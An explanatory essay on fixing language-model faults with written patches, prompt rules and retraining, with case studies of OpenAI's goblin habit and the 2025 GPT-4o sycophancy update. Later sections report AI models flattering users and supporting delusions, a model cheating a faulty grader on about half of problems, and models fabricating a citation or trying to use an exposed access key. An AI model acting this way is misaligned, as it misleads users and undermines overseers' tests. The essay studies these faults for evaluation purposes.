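Fine-tuning on restaurant slang can teach a model that "bomb" is always positive, because the examples fit that rule as well as the one the developer intended. The developer can remove the ambiguity by stating the intended rule. Murty and colleagues built a review classifier that accepts corrections, which they call patches, written as sentences such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Once the model has learned to use patches, developers can add, reword or delete them without retraining it.

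### How a patch changes an answer

Each patch has a condition ("food is described as bomb") and a consequence ("food is good"). The researchers added two components to the language model T5 to handle them. The gate estimates the probability that the condition is true of a review. The interpreter takes the review and the consequence and produces a new prediction. The patched model then mixes the new prediction with the original one:

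patched output = gate × interpreter's output + (1 − gate) × original output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.20 probability of being positive, the gate returns 0.9 and the interpreter returns 0.95. The patched probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, so the label changes to positive. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", suppose the original probability is 0.05, the gate returns 0.02 and the interpreter returns 0.60. The patched probability is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.061, so the label stays negative.

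Other patches name the label directly, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative", and need no interpreter. When a library contains several patches, the model uses only the one with the highest gate probability.

Murty and colleagues trained both components on short artificial reviews, each paired with a patch. This training can produce shortcuts too. If a review calls the food "yummy" and the patch explains that yummy food is good, the model can learn the word "yummy" and ignore the patch. The researchers therefore replaced many of the adjectives with invented words such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meanings changed from one example to the next, so that only the patch showed whether "The food was wug" was praise or a complaint.

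The model could also have copied its answer from the patch, predicting "positive" whenever the consequence was "food is good". To prevent this, the researchers made sure the consequence alone did not predict the label. Without the invented words, average accuracy on tests that depended on the patch fell from 70.6% to 55.6%.

### Restaurant slang

The main test used 1,784 real reviews containing slang such as "bomb", "dope" and "suck". The control set used the same words in their ordinary sense. The researchers compared the method with simple word-replacement rules and with placing the patch text in front of the review without a gate or interpreter.

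| Accuracy | Slang reviews | Control set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| Word-replacement rules | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Patch text in front of the review | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Language patches | 93.2% | 100.0% |

The patches removed over a third of the errors on slang. Word replacement helped too, but it changed sentences it should have left alone. One rule replaces "bomb" with "good" in any review that mentions a restaurant, so "The bomb was found by the police at the restaurant" becomes "The good was found by the police at the restaurant".

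The control set has only 67 sentences, so the perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The methods still differ clearly, since word replacement caused eight errors and the patch text alone caused twenty.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. Two patches about star ratings raised accuracy on reviews containing the word "star" from 93.1% to 94.5%. A word-matching rule lowered accuracy to 92.7%, partly because it matched sentences like "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent".

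### Patches that help only in combination

The second task was to decide whether a text shows that two people are married. The model often confused having a child with someone and being that person's child. Murty and colleagues wrote seven patches, which together raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9. They also tried each patch alone.

| Patches in use | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None, original model | 65.5 |
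| None, after training to use patches | 61.4 |
| A and B have a son: married | 66.8 |
| A is the widow of B: married | 63.6 |
| A and B have a daughter: married | 61.9 |
| A is the son of B: not married | 58.9 |
| B is the son of A: not married | 57.5 |
| A is the daughter of B: not married | 50.7 |
| B is the daughter of A: not married | 49.4 |
| All seven | 72.9 |

The researchers write that every patch lowered the score when used alone, but in their figures the one about having a son raised it slightly. Comparing the patches with the original model also makes them look a little worse than they are, because learning to use patches had already lowered the model's score by 4.1 points, to 61.4. Compared with that score, three patches raised performance and four lowered it.

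This is because the gate often gave high probabilities to false conditions but still ranked conditions in roughly the right order. For a sentence about a couple with a daughter, it might return 0.7 for "A is the daughter of B" and 0.9 for "A and B have a daughter". If the library contains only the first patch, the model will probably answer "not married". Adding the second patch corrects the answer because the model uses the patch with the higher probability.

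Patches in such a library depend on each other, so deleting one can cause errors on inputs where the model then picks a worse one. On this task, the patches also changed the labels of unrelated inputs. The chosen patch's condition was true for only 42.9% of the inputs whose label changed. It was true for only 72.3% of those where the change corrected an error, so the model sometimes gave the right answer by accident.

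### How many examples a sentence replaces

Murty and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on 2 to 128 labelled examples to see how many it needed to match the patches. It needed more than 100 on both the star-rating reviews and the marriage task. On the slang reviews, 16 were enough, but accuracy on the control set fell sharply as the number of examples grew.

The comparison leaves out some of the work behind the patches. The researchers read 10 to 20 of the model's errors before writing patches for a dataset. They also had to write templates in advance for the kinds of patch they expected, and they expect the model to do badly on completely new kinds, such as patches that require counting.

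Running time also grows in proportion to the number of patches, because the gate has to check every patch for every input. A quick similarity search could first produce a shortlist. The model uses only one patch at a time, so it can't combine "caviar is a kind of food" with another patch about how to read descriptions of caviar.

### When several people correct the same model

Choosing the patch with the highest gate probability is a crude way to settle conflicts, but fine-tuning has no way to settle them, and one person's correction can undo another's. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) presents CoDev, a system that addresses this problem using examples instead of written rules. Each user teaches the model one concept, such as that mentioning a religion does not make a sentence positive or negative.

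CoDev trains a small local model on the user's few examples of a concept and compares it with the global model, which everyone shares. GPT-3 writes new sentences within the concept, and CoDev mainly shows the user the ones the two models disagree on. The user's label corrects whichever model was wrong. In one session, the global model labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative, which the user considered a bug. The local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral, and the user corrected that too. After each new concept, CoDev compares the global model with everyone's earlier local models to look for regressions.

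Khani and Ribeiro tried CoDev on the duplicate-question topics that Ribeiro and Lundberg had repaired with AdaTest. CoDev soon found about five more types of bug in each topic. It started from AdaTest's tests, so some of these discoveries may be due to a longer search.

They then measured interference between two of the repaired topics. They trained one model on the first topic and another on both, and examined 50 question pairs from the first topic on which the models disagreed. With AdaTest's data, adding the second topic made 24 correct answers wrong and corrected 2 wrong ones. With CoDev's data, it made 7 wrong and corrected 5. The remaining pairs were invalid, off topic or had no clear label. The sample contained only disagreements, so these numbers do not show how often interference occurs overall.

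More data can resolve interference when the users' wishes are compatible, but not when two users want different labels for the same sentence. Khani and Ribeiro offer no solution for that case. Written patches offer a solution if each user can have a separate library of them. Murty and colleagues tested reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse. Their original model gave the label that a patch specified 52.1% of the time, and with the patch it did so 79.6% of the time. The restaurant guide and the company that trains waiters could therefore share one model. A comment filter that makes a single decision for everyone on a website cannot satisfy both sides this way.

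### The dispute over fixing bugs as they appear

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* that developers should not maintain AI systems mainly by waiting for users to report bugs and then fixing them one by one, even though quick corrections make this tempting. They point to a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck in 2023 and another that knocked down child-sized dummies near a stopped school bus in 2025. They think Tesla probably fixed the problem with fire trucks but not the broader problem of public service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby. This is a guess, and the news reports they cite concern two different driving systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

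Their proposal is to list the conditions a system must handle, using sources such as safety requirements and driving handbooks, and to match each failure to a condition on the list. Developers would then repair the whole condition. A simple mathematical model supports the proposal. Suppose there are *M* bugs in *K* equal groups, and each round exposes one of the *M* bugs at random, whether or not the developers have already fixed it. If a repair of a single bug succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of rounds needed to fix everything is

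(*M* ÷ *p*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*).

If developers repair whole groups, with probability of success *q*, the expected number is

(*K* ÷ *q*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*).

With 1,000 bugs divided into 50 groups, and with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.45, repairing bugs one at a time takes about 8,300 rounds, while repairing them in groups takes about 500. Repairing them one at a time is slow mainly because the last few bugs take so long to appear.

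The advantage depends on assuming that one successful repair fixes all 20 bugs in a group and causes no new errors. Chang and colleagues say that ignoring new errors affects both approaches equally. But a broader repair changes the model's behaviour on more inputs, so it has more chances to go wrong, as Ribeiro and Lundberg's first repair for sentences about immigration did.

Chang and colleagues accept that an urgent failure calls for an immediate, targeted fix. They also concede that fixing bugs individually may be enough when the bugs are few or have little in common.

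Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, argue for quick fixes because major new versions of a model are expensive and infrequent, which can leave customers with known faults for months. They trained a short sequence of 50 artificial "words", each a list of numbers, to go in front of every input. This patch made small open models less toxic and less biased, in some tests bringing them close to a safer reference model, while the plain instruction "Generate safe responses" barely reduced toxicity. The model's own parameters do not change, so removing the patch restores the old behaviour exactly. However, people cannot tell when the patch will take effect by reading its numbers.

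A quick fix can apply well beyond the mistake that prompted it, depending on how the developer describes the bug. For example, after seeing one mistake about tacos, a developer might write "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", which covers every other food as well.

### Prompt instructions as patches in current models

Putting the patch text in front of the review worked poorly in 2022, but the model used, T5, was small and had little ability to follow instructions. Murty and colleagues thought larger models might do better. Developers can now add a correction to a chatbot's prompt in ordinary language, as OpenAI did with its instruction about goblins (covered in the next section).

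In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 initially produced valid plans for only 26 of 100 test problems. Adding written corrections for the first wrong step in its earlier plans improved the results substantially. Other models could also use a set of corrections collected for DeepSeek-V3.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned users' complaints into lasting rules for AI agents, such as cleaning up temporary files before finishing, and then gave the agents new tasks. The table shows how often, on two sets of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's output broke at least one of a simulated user's preferences.

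| | ClawArena | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| No rules from earlier tasks | 100.0% | 56.2% |
| Relevant rules in the prompt | 55.5% | 14.1% |
| Rules in the prompt, plus automatic checks | 39.2% | 12.6% |

The written rules accounted for most of the improvement in both cases, but on ClawArena the model still broke a preference more than half the time. Automatically checking the model's actions and drafts and asking it to revise them reduced these violations further. In a smaller test based on one person's coding sessions, six models met 31.6% of the user's preferences without rules, 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt, and 70.1% when each rule also had explicit conditions and a check. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan and then did not follow it.

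The newest models also break instructions while otherwise completing a task. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on office and household errands using simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In 30.6% of failed attempts at tasks with added instructions, the model achieved the right result but broke an instruction. This share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the task writers added instructions intended to make a strong model fail. How well a model complied depended on the type of rule. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the rules about when to ask for clarification, but the best model on rules about procedure, GLM 5.2, still broke 10.0% of them.

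#### Applying a rule only where it belongs

A model that follows an instruction may also apply it too widely, which the gate was meant to prevent. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested rules that required a particular decision whenever a medical note contained a code word such as "velvet". Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed these rules 85% to 96% of the time. They usually ignored similar words, such as "satin", but were right in only 28% to 31% of cases when the note contained a longer word like "velvetwood", although "velvetwood" arguably does contain the code word. The word-replacement rules for "bomb" had a similar problem.

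An instruction can also be too broad. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes an automatic system that revised the prompt of an agent filling in table cells. Without a new analysis of the agent's errors, the system told it to "write your best estimate" when unsure of a value. The agent's test score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and 12 of the 13 new errors were entries in cells that should have been blank.

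Current models may already separate the functions of Murty and colleagues' gate and interpreter. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that models given a rule of the form "if P, then A, else B" test the condition first and turn the result into an answer in later layers. Some developers still put a separate gate outside the model. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a second model decides whether a rule's condition is true of an input. It isn't shown what the rule recommends, so a useful-looking recommendation cannot influence the decision. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) uses 15 text patterns, such as the phrase "each end", that signal likely mistakes by GPT-4o-mini. When a pattern appears, the program adds a correction and a worked example to the prompt.

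A gate of this kind also keeps the prompt short. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 simple rules at once, such as words to include and the number of paragraphs to write. No model followed every rule when given 80. Following all 80 is a strict standard, since a model that independently followed each rule 95% of the time would meet it in fewer than 2% of its answers (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017). Patches for separate bugs would also rarely all apply to the same input. Still, the result suggests that a prompt is a poor place to store a long and growing list of corrections.

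#### Corrections that upset each other

When several models work in sequence, correcting one can cause errors in another. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) gives the example of a system in which one component tended to return product names instead of catalogue numbers. The prompts of later components had come to depend on receiving names, so correcting the earlier component could disrupt the later ones.

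Two rules for the same model can also conflict in ways that are hard to see. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 write short programs under written rules. Every failure to comply came from a rule that left its scope open, such as "invalid input must raise an exception", which doesn't define invalid input. In one case, a model applied a rule so broadly that it overrode another of the user's decisions. Mitsui asked each model five times to compare the two rules' wording, and neither found the conflict. Running the program on an example input saved with the earlier decision revealed the conflict immediately.

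## Two behaviour faults that reached ChatGPT users

OpenAI also used a written instruction as the last part of its repair for a fault that no answer key could have caught. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, even in conversations where they were out of place. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, but the models kept repeating these metaphors.

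### How OpenAI found the pattern

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

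A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI gives no starting rate and says the level did not look especially alarming. If the rate was low, ordinary tests had little chance of revealing the change. Suppose one reply in 10,000 originally contained the word. A test set of 1,000 replies would then contain an average of 0.1 such replies before the launch and 0.275 after it, so most test sets would contain none in either case. Telling the two rates apart with confidence would take roughly 100,000 replies, with about 10 mentions before the launch and 27 or 28 after it.

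A few months later, users and employees noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each based on a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

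Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

- "Nerdy": 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- everything else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.34

Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent in the "Nerdy" slice as elsewhere.

With ChatGPT's volume of traffic, chance cannot explain such a gap. OpenAI also took it as evidence against a general internet fashion for goblins, which should have affected all the personalities more evenly. But the gap alone doesn't show that training caused it, because people who choose "Nerdy" may talk about fantasy games more than other users do, and the prompt includes an instruction to use playful language.

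### Tracing the habit to a reward

OpenAI suspected that training was the cause because mentions of the creatures had become more common from one model to the next. Its chat models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

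OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were or how many datasets it examined. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16. If the scores had nothing to do with creatures, those answers would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. That would be convincing if OpenAI had checked only one signal, but if it had checked 20 unrelated ones, the chance of at least one such result would be nearly one in four. The finding is more credible than that calculation suggests because the signal belonged to the same personality where most of the mentions occurred.

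The comparison also doesn't separate the word from the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. A counterfactual edit could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and rescoring the answer, but OpenAI reports no such test. It found other creatures among the models' tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. That range suggests the reward favoured a whimsical style more than one word.

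### Why the habit spread beyond "Nerdy"

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

Mentions can grow by the same factor with and without the prompt and still leave the 78-fold gap. For example, if they rose from 1 to 5 per 100 answers with the prompt and from 1 to 5 per 7,800 answers without it (invented rates), both rates would be five times as high, and the first would still be 78 times the second. A developer who looked only at where the mentions were concentrated could easily miss that they were becoming more common everywhere.

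The habit could spread because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training that makes a phrase more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others, and nothing in the Nerdy reward prevented this. OpenAI also fine-tunes models on answers its models have written. Some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and a model fine-tuned on such answers would mention goblins more often. Its answers could then enter the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

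In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in two small open models. They fine-tuned the models under one system prompt on answers that always included "goblin", and then tested them under other prompts. The table shows how often the models used the word after training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model | Training | Same prompt | Other prompts |
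|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With a penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With a penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty discourages changes during training to how the model answers without a system prompt. It kept the habit mostly limited to the training prompt, even though the researchers applied the penalty under only one other condition.

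They trained separate models under 15 prompts and found that how far a habit spread beyond its training prompt depended on the prompt. For each prompt, they measured how much the model's internal activity differed from its activity with no system prompt. Across four habits, including the goblin habit, a larger difference tended to go with a habit that stayed more confined to its training prompt (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). They suggest that all prompts share a default persona. On this view, training under an ordinary prompt changes that persona, while training under an unusual one mostly changes behaviour under that prompt.

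This fits OpenAI's case only partly. Zhao and colleagues used a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds much like "Nerdy". After training under it, the model mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. If OpenAI's models behaved the same way, the reward alone should have caused less spread, and the reuse of answers may have mattered more. But the experiment trained small models on finished answers, while OpenAI rewarded answers that much larger models wrote during training.

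### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers, but it could not remove the third of them that came from outside that personality. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words.

These changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the drawing looked more like a goblin.

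Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the agent's prompt. As quoted by Willison (2026), it begins "Never talk about goblins" and also rules out gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creature that is not clearly relevant to the request. The rule appears twice in instructions of more than 3,500 words, according to an article quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026).

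A few days after OpenAI published its explanation, the TidBITS writer was preparing a presentation with ChatGPT and received lines such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." The writer then added "don't mention goblins!" to the personal instructions that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. The habit was still reaching users, but because this happened in ChatGPT, it isn't evidence that the Codex instruction failed. OpenAI didn't report how often models mention goblins when trained after the changes to the reward and the data, which would be the best test of the repair.

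An instruction may also be too weak to stop a behaviour that training has rewarded. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which accepted a solution if the model supplied its own meaningless test. After training, the model cheated this way on 49.8% of new problems, and on 53.6% when the prompt forbade cheating. Adding the penalty during training reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt tested, and the model kept most of its improvement on the real task.

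### The update that flattered users

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update because of a more serious fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a milder example. A user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

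OpenAI also traced this fault to rewards, though with less certainty. It trains each update on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

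To see how a new signal can have this effect, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The honest answer scores higher on the main signal in both rows. But once user approval has more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer has the higher total, so training makes flattery more likely.

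OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that the changes "may have played a part". It did not publish the weights, or results from retraining the model without the new signal. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that teams at the company found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### What the checks showed before release

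Four kinds of evidence could have stopped the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (A/B test) | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the company had tried several versions on users. Users preferred the one it chose, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users excessively.

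The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had favoured answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the trial judged the model by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both. Held-out data has a similar weakness when it contains the same shortcut as the training data. The expert testers, who applied a different standard, did sense a problem.

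In response to complaints, OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring GG, an earlier version from late March, and this took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them, so the rollback reduced the fault but did not remove it. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

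### Changes to the release process

In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose from several default personalities. The goblin habit later arose from training for a personality feature of this kind. The developer Willison (2025) found the first statement "relatively thin" but praised the longer one that followed. He compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

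In that second statement, OpenAI said that behaviour faults such as deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release, even if they were hard to measure and user trials looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, would give expert testers' impressions more weight, and might let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

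*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's release report for two models in August 2026, includes scores for emotional reliance on the model but no separate score for sycophancy. It also describes another case in which tests and user trials disagreed. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the previous model. Trials with real users had shown no such increase. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the disagreement.

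As in the 2025 decision, favourable results from users outweighed a warning from another source, but in this case OpenAI measured the warning and published it. The user trials also looked for undesirable responses, which is a better check than asking whether people liked the model.

Outside tests suggest that ChatGPT did become less sycophantic. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. Another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded the replies. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour such as flattery and support for delusions. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one point per turn for sycophancy, with each instance scored from one to three.

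### Whether these faults are bugs

The definition of a bug used so far is hard to apply to these faults, because neither can be judged against a correct answer in the usual sense. A reply can call a formatting error a goblin and still explain it accurately, and a business plan may deserve the praise it gets. Whether either fault is a bug therefore depends on what users want, and users disagreed about that.

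The disagreement about the goblins is mostly about taste, because the habit is a bug only for people who want plain answers. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* favours keeping them ("Keep AI weird, I say"), while the TidBITS writer wanted them gone. OpenAI can satisfy both, since its account of the goblins includes a command that removes the instruction from Codex.

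Sycophancy is a harder case because people may like each flattering answer and still end up worse off. If "what users want" meant whatever earns a thumbs-up, the April update would have been an improvement. OpenAI instead judged the update against its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. The Model Spec is only a partial specification, but OpenAI wrote it and put it ahead of the preferences users had shown in the trial.

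Users later made the opposite complaint. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The investigation also found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. The withdrawn update was available for only a few days, so it can't account for cases that developed over months. The cases still show why user approval is an inadequate standard.

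Both faults are also matters of frequency or degree. A single reply that mentions a goblin is not a failure, so a behavioural test would have to limit the rate, for example to one mention per 10,000 replies to questions that are not about creatures. Someone has to choose that limit, much as a researcher chooses the threshold for an error slice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured whether models gave people more reasons for or against the choice they already favoured. Every model tested, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, gave more reasons in favour, and there was no significant trend after 2024. But some people already favour a good choice, and an honest adviser would support them, so the right target for sycophancy measured this way may not be zero.

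With a counterfactual edit, a tester doesn't have to decide how much praise is right. The tester could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and compare the model's assessments. If the model rates the plan higher when the user claims it, and the difference is larger than rewording alone would cause, the model is favouring the user. The tester still has to set a limit on how large a difference is acceptable.

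The definition also requires a describable kind of input. For sycophancy, this could be messages in which people present their own ideas or feelings. For the goblin habit, it was at first any conversation under the Nerdy prompt. After the habit spread, the inputs had little in common, so the fault was easier to describe by its output, which a tester could find by searching for a word.

Some faults become visible only across several turns of a conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether it should continue, instead of taking the obvious next step. Each question was harmless on its own, but the user eventually asked ChatGPT to stop. OpenAI found the case by having models search real conversations for signs that a user was becoming unhappy, then look for a fault that might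 explain it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. This method can find faults that nobody has written a test for, but it would probably miss flattery that users enjoy.

### What outsiders cannot check

Most of the evidence in both cases comes from OpenAI's private data. People outside the company cannot count goblins in all of ChatGPT's responses, so they cannot check the figures of 2.5% and 66.7%. They also cannot rescore the training answers, inspect the fine-tuning data, or retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappears. Sheahan's method has the same limitation because it requires access to users' conversations.

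Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction appeared in a file that OpenAI had published with the code for Codex, so outsiders could inspect it. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, the press covered the instruction before OpenAI gave its explanation. The instruction confirms that OpenAI wanted to suppress the habit, but it contains no information about the reward.

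The accounts of the GPT-4o update also differ on what the company knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Without the internal records, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lacked a warning about this fault or received one and discounted it.

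Testing the models from outside is difficult too. Most researchers use the developer interface, which lets them send thousands of questions automatically, but the same model may behave differently in the ChatGPT app. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the developer interface as in the app. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

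Results can also go out of date without notice. In tests of GPT-5 through the developer interface in August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with a delusion. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October with the same 14 opening messages, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin, although the model's name had not changed. A different team ran the August test, so small differences in method may have contributed, but outsiders cannot rerun the test on the August version of the model.

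In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a policy of publishing reports of misbehaviour sooner, even if it had not fully explained or corrected the fault. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six reports, including one about a model that made up a citation and one about another model that tried to use an exposed access key. The policy gives outsiders earlier notice of faults, but OpenAI still decides which ones to report.
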